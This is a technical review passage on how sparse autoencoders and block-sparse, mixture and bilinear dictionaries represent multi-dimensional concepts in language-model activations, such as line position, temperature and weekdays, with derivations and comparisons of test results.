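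Gurnee and colleagues compared crosscoders of different sizes and found latents with very similar ranges in each. Larger dictionaries therefore did not divide the count ever more finely, as Michaud and colleagues feared they might. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the pattern. If so, the result may not extend to a circle, which has no starting point. They did see another kind of splitting, in which three latents covered about the same 20 to 45 characters, but one fired for every line width, another fired more on long lines and the third fired more near the end of a line.

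### The same pattern in public SAEs

The original study used a private model and an unusual dictionary, but T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar latents in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of 150 characters and ranked latents by how much their average activation varied with position in the line. This ranking favors position-sensitive latents but does not determine where they peak. The peaks of the top 20 were spread over almost the whole line. For example, one Llama latent peaked near character 62, and one Gemma latent near character 69.

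Because every line had the same width, a character's distance from the start of the line nearly determined its distance from the end. The Llama latent that peaked near character 62 could instead be responding to the roughly 88 characters that remained. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using line widths from 15 to 150.

T-Tech also projected the average activations onto the space spanned by the selected latents' decoder directions, and the result nearly overlapped with the original curve in the first five principal components. This test is more lenient than the restricted $R^2$ because it uses the original activations instead of the latents' own activations. Models in the GPT-2 family correctly predicted at most 19.7% of the line breaks, compared with 77.9% for Gemma 2 9B, and GPT-2's position latents had less regular tuning curves.

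Automatic labels often only partly matched these latents' role in tracking position. An automatic labeler works from a selection of text snippets, and "about 60 characters into the line" is not an obvious description of any snippet. Gurnee and colleagues had the same trouble with dozens of their own latents, which seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They understood how these latents differed only after testing them on text with controlled line widths.

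### "Cold weather" and the temperature scale

The labels look right for temperature. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work by Bhalla and colleagues, describes two latents at opposite ends of Llama's temperature curve, labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments".

Someone looking for passages about cold weather could reasonably start with the first latent. Whether "cold weather" is a unit-level concept depends on the latent's specificity and sensitivity, and its place on a curve does not count against it. The label describes what the latent responds to, and checking it does not require knowing about the rest of the scale.

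The same latent is a poor measure of temperature. If it is inactive at both 70 and 95 degrees, its activation can't distinguish them. Within its range, a weaker activation might mean a milder day, but it might also mean that the text mentions the cold only in passing. One also can't tell from its label that another latent covers the opposite end of the scale. To estimate the temperature, one needs to know which latents belong to the scale and how their ranges overlap.

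The model itself distinguishes more than hot and cold. Bhalla and colleagues moved its activation along the temperature curve in a sentence that ended "outside, which is", and the probabilities of seven possible next words, from "freezing" to "burning", changed smoothly. Earlier experiments with weekdays showed that smooth output doesn't prove that every intermediate point has a meaning, but a continuous scale is more plausible for temperature because there are temperatures between any two named values.

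"Cold weather" can therefore be a unit-level concept in an SAE that represents "temperature" only through a group of latents. Whether the single latent or the group matters depends on the question. The single latent may explain why a model recommended a coat, but not how it compared 38 degrees with 45. Gurnee and colleagues make a related point about counting. They accept that describing the model with separate latents can be accurate, but say it carries a "complexity tax", because the interactions among many count and width latents can be described much more simply as one rotation of a curve.

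### Finding which latents belong together

A researcher who already has a list of temperatures can find the temperature latents by running the SAE on them. Without such a list, the group has to come from the latents' firing patterns. Bhalla and colleagues use the couplings of the Ising model introduced earlier, in which $s_i$ is 1 when latent $i$ fires and −1 when it does not. The model implies that

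$$P(s_i=1\mid\text{all other latents})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-2\,(h_i+\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}s_j)\big)}$$

When latent $j$ switches on, the odds that latent $i$ fires are multiplied by $e^{4J_{ij}}$. A coupling of 0.5 raises the odds about 7.4 times, and a coupling of −0.5 lowers them by the same factor. If the coupling is zero and the other latents are known, knowing whether $j$ is on doesn't help predict whether $i$ fires.

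Bhalla and colleagues fit the couplings by choosing the values that best predict each latent from all the others, with a penalty on large couplings. They then run a standard algorithm that finds tightly connected groups in a network. It uses the size of each coupling and ignores the sign, because latents for different days belong to one concept even though they exclude each other. They then check whether the activations within a group vary along only a few dimensions.

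Exclusion is harder to detect than joint firing. Two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in 1,000 will fire together only about once in a million tokens, which is hard to distinguish from never. Exclusion is easier to detect among tokens where a general weekday latent fires. If the Monday and Tuesday latents were independent there, they would fire together on about one token in 49, so far fewer tokens are needed to see that they don't.

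Bhalla and colleagues use the average sign of the couplings to classify a large group as shattered if the average is low enough and as diluted if it is closer to zero. Their definition allows any cutoff between −1 and 0, so the classification can depend on which cutoff is chosen. For example, the ten count latents form 45 pairs. If the nine pairs of neighbors had positive couplings and all the other pairs had negative ones, the average sign would be −0.6. If latents two places apart also had positive couplings, it would be −0.24.

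### Couplings compared with similar directions

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways to measure whether two latents belong together:

- the cosine similarity of their decoder directions
- the chance that one fires given that the other does
- the correlation between their activation strengths
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often they fire together with what chance predicts
- the Ising coupling

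They took the top three latents for each of three concepts (colors, days and temperature) as a reference. A good measure should give high values for pairs of latents within a trio and low values for pairs from different trios. The Ising coupling and the conditional chance of firing separated the concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed to separate them.

Latents for distant parts of a curve can have low cosine similarity, and so can latents that jointly span a subspace. If the weekdays were evenly spaced on a circle, neighboring days would have a similarity of 0.62, but days three apart would have a similarity of −0.90. Engels and colleagues could still find the weekday circle in Mistral 7B because they linked each latent to its nearest neighbors, and these links formed a chain around the circle. Cosine similarity therefore works better for tracing a densely covered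 curve than for comparing three latents spread around it.

The test may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If Bhalla and colleagues picked the three latents with the same step-by-step method as in the reconstruction test, each choice favored a direction unlike the ones before it. The comparison used only nine latents, so it is a demonstration rather than a benchmark. It also gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to the much simpler conditional chance of firing, which did as well. In theory, the Ising model has the advantage of removing indirect links, but this should matter more among thousands of latents than among nine.

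### What the groups recovered

Bhalla and colleagues applied the full method to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64. The method found separate groups for temperature, colors and political bias without being given those concepts. It also found a group they had not looked for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. A list of individually labeled latents could hide this concept, because the scale appears only when the latents are put together. Grouping can't show whether Llama uses that scale. Testing that would take interventions like the ones on the character count.

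The groups of latents seem better at locating a concept than at encoding its exact value. For days and colors, Bhalla and colleagues compared several plots based on the top three latents. The clearest plot showed the model's original activations projected onto the space spanned by the three decoder directions. Plots of the latents' activations and of the reconstruction from them were less faithful. Some loss is unsurprising with only three latents, and a larger group might preserve more.

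They also compared different types of SAE. The decoder directions matched only weakly, but the latents' activations matched strongly when the inputs came from a single manifold. This supports their suggestion that unstable latents can cover a stable shape. However, a comparison between types of SAE does not directly explain differences between random starts. Also, two SAEs that both reconstruct the same points well must both preserve the distances between them, so some agreement is expected.

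Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable" and describe it as a workaround until better methods exist. Latents that respond to several concepts are a problem because their couplings connect groups that should be separate. The digit latents could cause the opposite problem. If they fire on all numbers, the method might group them with latents for prices and page numbers and leave the decade latents on their own, so neither group would represent the full year.

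In Bhalla and colleagues' analysis, compact capture and shattering both produce well-defined groups, but the mixed couplings of a diluted code do not. The method is therefore least dependable on diluted codes, and they place most of today's SAEs in that regime.

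## How dictionaries with multi-dimensional units work

To read a year or a temperature from an ordinary SAE, you have to work out after training which latents belong together. The alternative is to build the groups into the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds, each in its own low-dimensional subspace. If an activation contains a weekday and a temperature, the method has to find which two subspaces are in use and where the point lies in each.

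An ordinary SAE limits both kinds of information, because its sparsity rule applies to every active latent. Fel and colleagues' block-sparse featurizers limit only the number of active subspaces and leave the position inside each one free. Their unit is a block, a set of $b$ directions that switch on together and whose coefficients can take any combination of values. With $b=1$, a block is a single latent, except that its activation can be negative.

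The position inside a block is still a population code, because no single number in the block gives it. But the dictionary now specifies which numbers have to be read together.

### Why the penalty counts blocks

Suppose there are $G$ blocks. In lightly adapted notation, Fel and colleagues write an activation as

$$x=\sum_{g=1}^{G}D_g z_g+\varepsilon$$

The $b$ columns of $D_g$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The vector $z_g$ holds the point's $b$ coordinates in block $g$ and is zero when the block is inactive. The noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction.

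They then assume a spike-and-slab prior for a block's coordinates before seeing the activation. The coordinates are exactly zero with probability $1-p$ (the spike), and with probability $p$ they are uniformly distributed over the ball of radius $R$ around zero (the slab).

The most probable code maximizes the prior times the probability of the activation given the code. Each inactive block contributes a factor of $1-p$ to the prior. Each active block contributes $p/V$, where $V$ is the volume of the ball. If $n$ blocks are active, the negative logarithm of the product is

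$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\lVert x-\sum_g D_g z_g\Big\rVert_2^2+n\log\frac{(1-p)\,V}{p}+\text{constant}$$

Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ and dropping the constant gives the block-sparse objective:

$$\min_z\ \tfrac12\Big\lVert x-\sum_g D_g z_g\Big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,n\qquad\text{with}\qquad \lambda=\sigma^2\log\frac{(1-p)\,V}{p}$$

Because the slab is flat, the penalty depends only on how many blocks are active, not on the position inside a block. Other slabs lead to similar objectives. A Gaussian slab adds a mild penalty on large coordinates, and a slab that falls off exponentially with distance from zero penalizes the sum of the blocks' norms.

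For example, let $p=0.01$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $R=10$. With two-dimensional blocks, $\lambda$ is about 0.10, so a block that overlaps with no other is worth switching on if its contribution is longer than about 0.45. With three-dimensional blocks, $\lambda$ rises to 0.13. Fel and colleagues consider this a reasonable penalty for the extra dimension, but whether $\lambda$ rises with dimension depends on $R$. If $R=1$, a 16-dimensional ball has a smaller volume than a disk, so a 16-dimensional block would have a lower penalty than a two-dimensional one. The derivation also compares the probability of an exact zero with a density, whose value depends on the unit of measurement. It therefore gives a good reason to count blocks but little guidance on how large the penalty should be.

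### Why only the norm matters

The directions in $D_g$ are one choice of axes for a subspace, and any rotation of them describes the same points equally well. If $Q$ is a rotation, then

$$D_g z_g=(D_g Q^{\top})(Q z_g)$$

A point with coordinates (3, 4) can have coordinates (5, 0) on rotated axes. An L1 penalty would be 7 for the first pair and 5 for the second, even though both describe the same point. Rotation can turn a pair of coordinates into any other pair of the same length, so a penalty that doesn't depend on the choice of axes can depend only on the norm of the coordinates, $\lVert z_g\rVert_2$.

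Fel and colleagues credit much older work for these ideas. In 2006, Yuan and Lin published the group lasso, a regression method with a penalty that keeps or drops whole groups of variables. Independent subspace analysis, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied to natural images in 2000, learns groups of image filters and pools each group's squared outputs. The pooled value shows that an edge is present but not exactly where its light and dark stripes fall, much like the response of complex cells in the visual cortex. Block-sparse methods use the same pooled value to decide whether a block is active, but also keep the block's coordinates.

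### Three ways to choose the active blocks

Finding the best set of blocks exactly is impractical for a large dictionary, because the problem is NP-hard. Fel and colleagues therefore propose three approximations. All of them reconstruct the activation as $\sum_g D_g z_g$ and differ in how they compute the code:

$$\text{vanilla: } z=\Pi_k(Wx+c)\qquad \text{Grassmannian: } z=\Pi_k(\gamma D^{\top}x)\qquad \text{group lasso: } z=\mathrm{sh}_\theta(Wx+c)$$

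The operator $\Pi_k$ is TopK for blocks: it keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. In the vanilla version, the encoder's parameters ($W$ and the bias $c$) are learned separately from the decoder's. Training also limits the size of each decoder block, because otherwise a block could be selected just by having larger coordinates and shorter directions, even though its contribution stayed the same.

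The Grassmannian version is named after the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. The directions within each block must stay perpendicular and have length 1, and training restores this property every 20 steps. The encoder is the decoder's transpose, multiplied by one learned number $\gamma$. It projects the activation onto each block's subspace, so if two active subspaces overlap, each projection also includes part of the other concept. A separate encoder, like the vanilla version's, can learn to subtract some of that contribution.

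The group lasso version has no fixed number of active blocks. It shortens every block by a learned threshold and removes those that are too short:

$$\mathrm{sh}_\theta(u)_g=\max\Big(1-\frac{\theta_g}{\lVert u_g\rVert_2},\,0\Big)\,u_g$$

Its loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the block norms. In practice, Fel and colleagues apply this penalty only while more blocks are active than they want. All three versions also train the blocks that narrowly missed selection to reconstruct what the selected blocks fail to reconstruct.

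None of these dictionaries uses a ReLU, so a block's coordinates can be negative. A block can therefore represent a centered circle with two directions, while an ordinary SAE needs at least three latents.

### One activation and two blocks

Suppose an activation has four entries, $x=(3,\ 4,\ 3.5,\ 0)$. The first block covers the plane of the first two entries, and the second covers the plane of the last two. If the encoder uses the entries unchanged, as the Grassmannian version does with $\gamma=1$, the blocks have coordinates (3, 4) and (3.5, 0), with norms of 5 and 3.5.

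If only one block may be active, the first is kept and the reconstruction is (3, 4, 0, 0), with a squared error of 12.25. The angle in the first plane is still 53 degrees. If that plane represented the days of the week, with Monday at 0 degrees, the code would be close to Tuesday.

A scalar dictionary with the same four directions and two active latents would keep the 4 and the 3.5. Its squared error is only 9, because it can pick any two numbers instead of a pair from one block. But it drops the 3, so the angle in the first plane becomes 90 degrees, which is closer to Wednesday. The scalar result also depends on the axes. If the first plane's axes were rotated so that the coordinates became (5, 0), the same rule would keep the 5 and the 3.5 and reconstruct the activation exactly. The block result is the same with either set of axes.

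With two active blocks, the reconstruction is exact. The group lasso version with a threshold of 2 would also keep both blocks but shorten them to (1.8, 2.4) and (1.5, 0). With a threshold of 4, only the first would remain, at (0.6, 0.8). Either way, the remaining blocks keep their angles, but the concepts look weaker than they are.

### Four related designs

Several other groups have built dictionaries with multi-dimensional units. Besides subspace-aware SAEs, they include SMixAE (a sparse mixture of autoencoders), mixtures of factor analyzers and bilinear autoencoders. All four take a model's activation $x$ as input, but they differ in the later steps:

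| Design | Which units are active | What a unit's code contains | What the design reconstructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace-aware SAE | a fixed number of groups with the largest norms | a position in a subspace | $x$ |
| SMixAE | the experts with the largest norms in a batch | a position in a small bottleneck | $x$ |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | all regions, weighted by how probably each one produced $x$ | a weight and a position around the region's center | $x$ |
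| Bilinear autoencoder | no fixed number; a penalty favors units that respond to few inputs | one number | all pairwise products of the entries of $x$ |

The subspace-aware SAE, which Dalili and Mahdavi designed after showing how sparsity penalties favor many directions for one concept, is close to the vanilla block version. An encoder $E_g$ turns the activation into a few numbers for group $g$, the groups with the largest norms stay on, and a decoder $D_g$ turns their numbers into a contribution to the reconstruction. The design's main addition is a penalty that limits how many dimensions each group uses:

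$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_g\lVert D_gE_g\rVert_*$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the group transmits each independent direction from the input to the output. The penalty can shrink a singular value to zero if its direction contributes little to the reconstruction, so a group that could use six dimensions may end up using two.

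The same penalty discourages splitting a concept between groups. Suppose activations are spread evenly over a circle of radius 1, only one group can be active and $\lambda=0.1$. With one group for the whole circle, the lowest loss is 0.19. If one group takes the points nearer the horizontal axis and another takes those nearer the vertical axis, the lowest loss is 0.33, because each group still has to transmit both dimensions and the penalty applies to both groups. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that for a concept spread evenly over a sphere, every optimal solution uses a single group if the group is large enough and the penalty is not too strong. Their proof covers one concept at a time, so it does not establish that the encoder selects the right groups when several concepts are present.

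SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026, first passes the activation through a linear layer and a leaky ReLU, a function that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Fel and colleagues describe the remaining steps. SMixAE divides the result among small networks called experts, and each expert compresses its share to a few numbers. It keeps the experts whose numbers have the largest norms across a batch of inputs and decodes them through their own weights and a shared output layer. Several experts can contribute to one activation, despite the word "mixture" in the name. Fel and colleagues suggest removing the leaky ReLU and selecting experts separately for each input, which would make the design almost a vanilla block-sparse featurizer.

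### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the space of activations into regions instead of starting from a sum. They use the mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that Ghahramani and colleagues described in 1996. It assumes that each activation comes from one region $c$, with probability $p_c$, and equals

$$x=\mu_c+W_c z+\varepsilon$$

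The vector $\mu_c$ is the center of the region, the columns of $W_c$ are the directions in which activations vary around it, and $z$ gives the position along those directions. The entries of the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent. Each region is therefore a Gaussian cloud that is wide in a few directions and narrow in the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, one region was centered on the token "National" and varied with the word's context, while another covered films and varied by genre.

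Training looks for the centers and directions that make the observed activations most probable, starting from clusters that a standard algorithm finds. Given a new activation, the model computes each region's responsibility, the probability that this region produced it:

$$r_c(x)=\frac{p_c\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_c,C_c)}{\sum_j p_j\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_j,C_j)}$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the Gaussian density and $C_c$ is the covariance of region $c$, which combines its directions with the noise. For each region, the model also estimates the position $\hat z_c$ that best explains the difference between the activation and the center. The reconstruction is the weighted average

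$$\hat x=\sum_c r_c(x)\,\big(\mu_c+W_c\hat z_c\big)$$

### Why picking one component cannot produce a sum

The responsibilities always add up to 1, which is a problem when an activation contains two concepts at once. Suppose weekdays and months lie on circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes, and a mixture has one zero-centered component for each circle. A text about a Tuesday in March produces the activation $m_1+m_2$, where $m_1$ is Tuesday's point and $m_2$ is March's.

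The weekday component explains the activation as approximately $m_1$ and the month component as approximately $m_2$. Both fit equally well, so each has a responsibility of one half, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat x\approx\tfrac12 m_1+\tfrac12 m_2$$

Each concept appears at half its strength, and the squared error is 0.5, the lowest possible with two weights that add up to 1. The weights also differ in meaning from a block's activation. Weights of one half represent uncertainty about whether a weekday or a month produced the activation, when in fact both did.

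A weighted average of points from the separate subspaces can equal the sum, since the average of $2m_1$ and $2m_2$ is $m_1+m_2$. Fel and colleagues' argument that no such average exists is therefore too strong as stated. Averaging fails to recover the sum when each component is fit to the activation on its own, because this yields $m_1$ and $m_2$ instead of $2m_1$ and $2m_2$.

A mixture could have a separate component for texts that mention both a weekday and a month. But if 100 concepts can appear four at a time, there are about 3.9 million combinations, and the largest mixtures that Shafran and colleagues trained had about 32,000 components. One component can cover several similar combinations, so far fewer than 3.9 million components might be enough. The mixture would still describe where the combinations lie without separating the concepts in them.

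Shafran and colleagues accept this because of evidence that activations cluster by meaning and vary in only a few ways within each cluster. If that is the more important structure, a region may be a more useful unit than a part of a sum, and a broad concept such as emotion can extend over several neighboring regions. Fel and colleagues kept the mixture's subspaces but discarded its weights. They chose the subspaces that best fit an activation and fitted their contributions jointly, though they call this a heuristic because it contradicts the assumption behind the model.

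### Bilinear autoencoders

A bilinear autoencoder makes each unit sensitive to a combination of directions by multiplying readings of the activation. In the basic version, which Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, present, a unit takes two projections and multiplies them:

$$z_i=(l_i\cdot x)(r_i\cdot x)$$

The decoder does not reconstruct $x$. It reconstructs the matrix $xx^{\top}$, which contains the product of every pair of entries in $x$. For GPT-2, whose activations have 768 entries, this matrix has 589,824. Training avoids writing it out. If $X$ is the matrix arranged as one long vector and $B$ is the encoder, then $z=BX$, the reconstruction is $B^{\top}z$, and the squared error is

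$$\lVert B^{\top}z-X\rVert^2=z^{\top}(BB^{\top})z-2z^{\top}z+\lVert x\rVert^4$$

The right-hand side needs only the units' values, the similarities between units and the length of the activation.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, extend this to composite units, which add up several squared projections:

$$z_i=\sum_j C_{ij}\,(w_j\cdot x)^2$$

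If a unit combines two perpendicular directions with equal weights, its value is the squared length of the activation's component in their plane. For the first block in the worked example, that would be $3^2+4^2=25$, the square of the block's norm. Such a unit responds equally to every day on a weekday circle. A unit with a negative weight on one direction can instead respond to another direction only when the first is absent.

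Unlike a block, this unit outputs a single number that shows whether a weekday is present but not which one. Its contribution to the reconstruction is also the same for all seven days, so other units have to encode which day it is. Dooms and colleagues see the circle by projecting the original activations onto the unit's main directions, which they compute from its weights without running any text through the model.

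A unit with a single squared projection also loses the sign of the projection. If the weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle and the unit points at Monday, its value is 1 for Monday, only 0.39 for Tuesday, and 0.81 for Thursday and Friday, which lie almost opposite Monday. Dooms and colleagues consider this an advantage when a model uses one direction and its opposite for the same concept. It would be confusing for weekdays, though a product of two *different* projections can preserve the sign. The design as a whole still cannot distinguish $x$ from $-x$, since both have the same matrix of products.

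Bilinear autoencoders have no TopK step. Sparsity comes from a penalty on how evenly each unit's values are distributed over the $n$ tokens in a batch:

$$H(z_i)=\frac{\lVert z_i-b_i\rVert_1/\lVert z_i-b_i\rVert_2-1}{\sqrt n-1}$$

In this formula, $z_i$ is the list of the unit's $n$ values and $b_i$ is a learned offset. $H$ is 0 if only one value differs from the offset and 1 if all of them differ by the same amount. For a unit that responds equally to 4 tokens out of 100, $H$ is 0.11. Multiplying all the differences by a constant leaves $H$ unchanged, so training cannot lower it just by weakening every response.

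Dooms and colleagues also argue that squared projections are naturally sparse, because in high-dimensional spaces they exceed a given threshold exponentially less often than ordinary projections do. But a squared projection exceeds 0.5 only if the projection itself exceeds about 0.71 in absolute value, while an ordinary latent only has to exceed 0.5. Much of the difference therefore comes from a stricter threshold, which an ordinary SAE could also use.

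### Reading a block without fixed axes

An individual coordinate in a block cannot be labeled the way a latent's activation can, because training could have arrived at any rotation of the block's axes. Fel and colleagues therefore use the block's norm to measure how strongly the concept is present. To see how the concept varies, they apply principal component analysis to the block's contributions $D_gz_g$ over many inputs.

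Principal component analysis usually produces a consistent set of axes, but not for an evenly filled circle. All directions in the circle's plane have equal variance, so the principal components are as arbitrary as the original coordinates. The angles between days remain meaningful, but a researcher needs labeled examples to tell which position is Monday.

The directions in a mixture of factor analyzers have the same ambiguity, and Shafran and colleagues say that only the subspace is meaningful. Yet they had a language model label both ends of individual directions as mostly about meaning or mostly about form. Those labels can describe real variation within a region, but rotating the directions would give an equally good solution and could have produced different labels.

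The norm is also an imperfect measure of presence. It works well for a circle centered on zero, where every value has the same norm. But if a block represented temperature as a line through zero, mild temperatures would have a norm near zero, and the block would switch off. A block can avoid this by using another dimension to move the line away from zero, as the first component of the weekday cone does for the circle in GPT-2.

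### Choosing the size of a block

The right size for a block is the number of dimensions its concept spans, which is two for a flat circle, three for a helix and more than two for a weekday loop that bends out of its plane. If blocks are too small, the concept is split across several of them, which then have to be matched up just as individual latents would.

A larger block can represent anything a smaller one can, so reconstruction error favors larger blocks and can't be used to find the right size. Fel and colleagues give every block in a dictionary the same size and compare sizes by how briefly the code can describe the activations. Shafran and colleagues give each region ten directions, as a compromise between capturing its variation and keeping training manageable. Dalili and Mahdavi still have to choose a maximum size, but their penalty can reduce the number of dimensions in use.

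The composite version of the bilinear autoencoder applies one sparsity penalty to the whole table of weights $C_{ij}$, so some units can combine many directions and others only a few. The researcher still has to choose the penalty's strength.

### Merging concepts in one block

A block with spare dimensions can hold more than one concept. For example, if "poodle" and "Tuesday" each need one direction and never occur together, a two-dimensional block can put them on perpendicular axes and reconstruct both exactly. Sharing also frees a block for something else without increasing the number of active blocks, since either concept activates only one. If two concepts often occur together, sharing reduces that number. The block objective therefore favors merging concepts, unlike an L1 penalty on latents, which favors splitting them.

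A block that holds two separate concepts can often be recognized from its contributions. If the concepts are "poodle" and "Tuesday", the contributions would lie on two separate lines. This is a mixture as Engels and colleagues define it, and their mixture index would detect it. Concepts that often occur together are harder to tell apart, because their contributions can fill the plane as those of a single two-dimensional concept would.

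Another difficulty is that one group can respond to several related concepts. In GPT-2, one six-dimensional group in the subspace-aware SAE responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own part of the space. The group could represent one concept, "calendar terms", or four separate concepts, and the plot alone isn't enough to tell which. The group's norm indicates only that some calendar term is present, so detecting months requires finding their region within the group's space and drawing a boundary around it.

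Like ordinary SAEs, block-based dictionaries treat each token separately. Fel and colleagues developed their versions on image models and suspect that these too would fit language or video poorly if applied directly. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun likewise call block sparsity "unlikely to be the right prior everywhere" and expect that data structured over time will need a different kind of unit.

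## How scalar and multi-dimensional dictionaries compare in tests

A block of six directions will usually reconstruct a concept better than one latent because it represents the concept with six numbers instead of one. For a fair comparison, both dictionaries should therefore have about the same number of parameters, which mostly means the same number of decoder directions, and use the same number of active numbers on each input. An SAE with an L0 of 120 should be compared with a dictionary that activates 20 blocks of six, not one that activates 120 blocks.

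Even then, the match is imperfect. An SAE needs two latents to represent both sides of a line through zero, while a block needs only one direction. But an SAE can combine any 120 of its latents, while a block dictionary must select its numbers in groups of six.

Fel and colleagues deal with this by counting bits. The better dictionary, by their standard, is the one that can transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy $\delta$ with the shortest message. For a dictionary $D$ with $G$ blocks, of which $k$ are active, the length is

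$$L_\delta(x)=\log_2\binom{G}{k}+L_\delta(z)+L_\delta(r)+\frac{1}{N}L(D)$$

The first term is the description length of the set of active blocks. The other terms are the description lengths of the blocks' coordinates $z$, the residual $r$ that the blocks leave unexplained, and the dictionary, whose description length is averaged over the $N$ tokens it encodes.

Suppose an SAE and a block dictionary both have 24,576 directions and 120 active numbers. Naming the SAE's 120 active latents takes about 1,089 bits, while naming 20 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 179 bits. Both messages must also include the 120 numbers, so to match the block dictionary's total, the SAE must save 910 bits elsewhere, for example by leaving a smaller residual. The formula somewhat disadvantages SAEs because it treats every combination of latents as equally likely. If certain latents tend to fire together, a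 better code could name them in fewer bits.

### Recovering known shapes

Researchers know which concepts are present in synthetic data, so they can check each one. Fel and colleagues tested their own block dictionaries on sums of points from a few shapes, such as lines, circles, spheres and tori, each in its own randomly oriented subspace. For each shape, they found the unit whose firing best predicted that the shape was present and measured the share of the shape's variance that this unit reconstructed. They considered 0.99 the highest attainable score.

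Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the Grassmannian version independently. They used 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes in a 128-dimensional space, and each of their 300,000 samples was the sum of points from four shapes. The dictionary had 256 blocks of three directions, with four blocks active at a time. Jerpelea and Ananthram compared it with an SAE that had the same number of parameters and a matching number of active latents. They also grouped the SAE's latents after training, using two methods based on firing statistics. One method used partial correlations, which measure the link between two latents with the others held fixed, much as the Ising couplings do.

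| Dictionary | Fel and colleagues | Jerpelea and Ananthram, independent concepts | Jerpelea and Ananthram, co-occurring concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.93–0.97 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SAE, ungrouped | about 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | not tested | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | not tested | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The ungrouped scores understate how well SAEs reconstruct these shapes. A latent that can't be negative can reconstruct at most half the variance of a line segment centered on zero, and at most a quarter of the variance of a centered circle. An SAE that reached both limits on an equal mix of segments and circles would average 0.375, even if its latents together reconstructed every shape perfectly. A score of 0.36 therefore mainly shows that a single latent can't reconstruct a whole shape.

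With independent concepts, grouping the SAE's latents by partial correlation closed about 70% of the gap between the SAE and the blocks. Much of the missing information was therefore in the SAE but spread over several latents. With co-occurring concepts, grouping closed just over half the gap, because the grouping methods can merge two concepts that often appear together. The blocks' score did not change. Grouping during training therefore did better than grouping afterwards, but by less than the gap in the ungrouped scores.

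Fel and colleagues also tested two of the related designs. SMixAE scored about 0.71, and their suggested changes raised its score to about 0.85. The mixture of factor analyzers scored about 0.38, but this rose to about 0.88 when they added its subspaces instead of averaging them, so its subspaces were mostly right.

All these data consist of sums of points from a few low-dimensional subspaces, as a block dictionary assumes. The tests can show whether training finds this structure when it exists, but not whether a language model's activations have it. Jerpelea and Ananthram also matched the number of active blocks to the number of shapes per sample, and the block size to the largest dimension of any shape. They expected these conditions to be ideal, yet the score was only 0.77. One likely reason is that their shapes need far more than 128 dimensions in total, so their subspaces have to overlap,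 which the Grassmannian encoder can't correct for.

### When two blocks split a concept

The other reason is that blocks can also split a concept. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten dictionaries from different random starts, most shapes needed one or two blocks to reach a score of 0.8, and the rest didn't reach it even with eight. One block almost always recovered line segments, spheres, helices and tori, but results for the other shapes varied between runs. A single block recovered each shape in at least one run, so no shape was inherently too difficult.

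Jerpelea and Ananthram compared when the blocks fired in two runs and found an almost one-to-one correspondence, except for blocks that shared a shape. The blocks look much more stable across runs than the language-model SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared, but synthetic data with clean concepts is an easier case.

Neither the size of the dictionary nor the limit on active blocks explained the splitting. Shapes were still split with 128, 256 and 512 blocks, even though 128 would be enough for one per shape. Raising the limit from four active blocks to eight made the splitting worse, and at eight no shape had a block to itself. Setting the limit too high therefore spreads concepts across blocks, as Bhalla and colleagues had found for latents.

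The two blocks in a pair represent different axes of the same shape, whereas latents that tile a curve each cover one region of it. Each block captures a flattened version of the whole shape, so the two versions have to be added to recover it. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to specialize in the same shape at around the third pass through the data. Their subspaces became more similar for a while, then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular.

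They tentatively suggest that both blocks first learn the axes along which the shape varies most. Each block then learns only from the samples on which it fires, which reinforces the differences between the two. Once each covers variation that the other misses, removing either would raise the error. They admit that this explanation is incomplete. Two perpendicular blocks would reconstruct the shape best by firing together, but these pairs did so only somewhat more often than chance.

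Tournament Top-K is their remedy. It changes how the dictionary chooses the active blocks for a sample:

1. It goes through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest.
2. If a block's subspace overlaps by more than 0.1 with that of a block it has already accepted, it skips the new block and records a win for the accepted one.
3. Otherwise, it accepts the block, and it stops when it has enough.
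4. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins excludes the other permanently.

The tournament starts after about 16 passes through the data, once the blocks have had time to specialize. If two blocks share a shape, the rule stops them from firing together, so each has to learn to reconstruct the whole shape alone. Their subspaces become more alike until the overlap passes 0.5 and one block takes over. If two blocks overlap early in training but represent different shapes, they tend to separate naturally, and the temporary exclusions do little harm.

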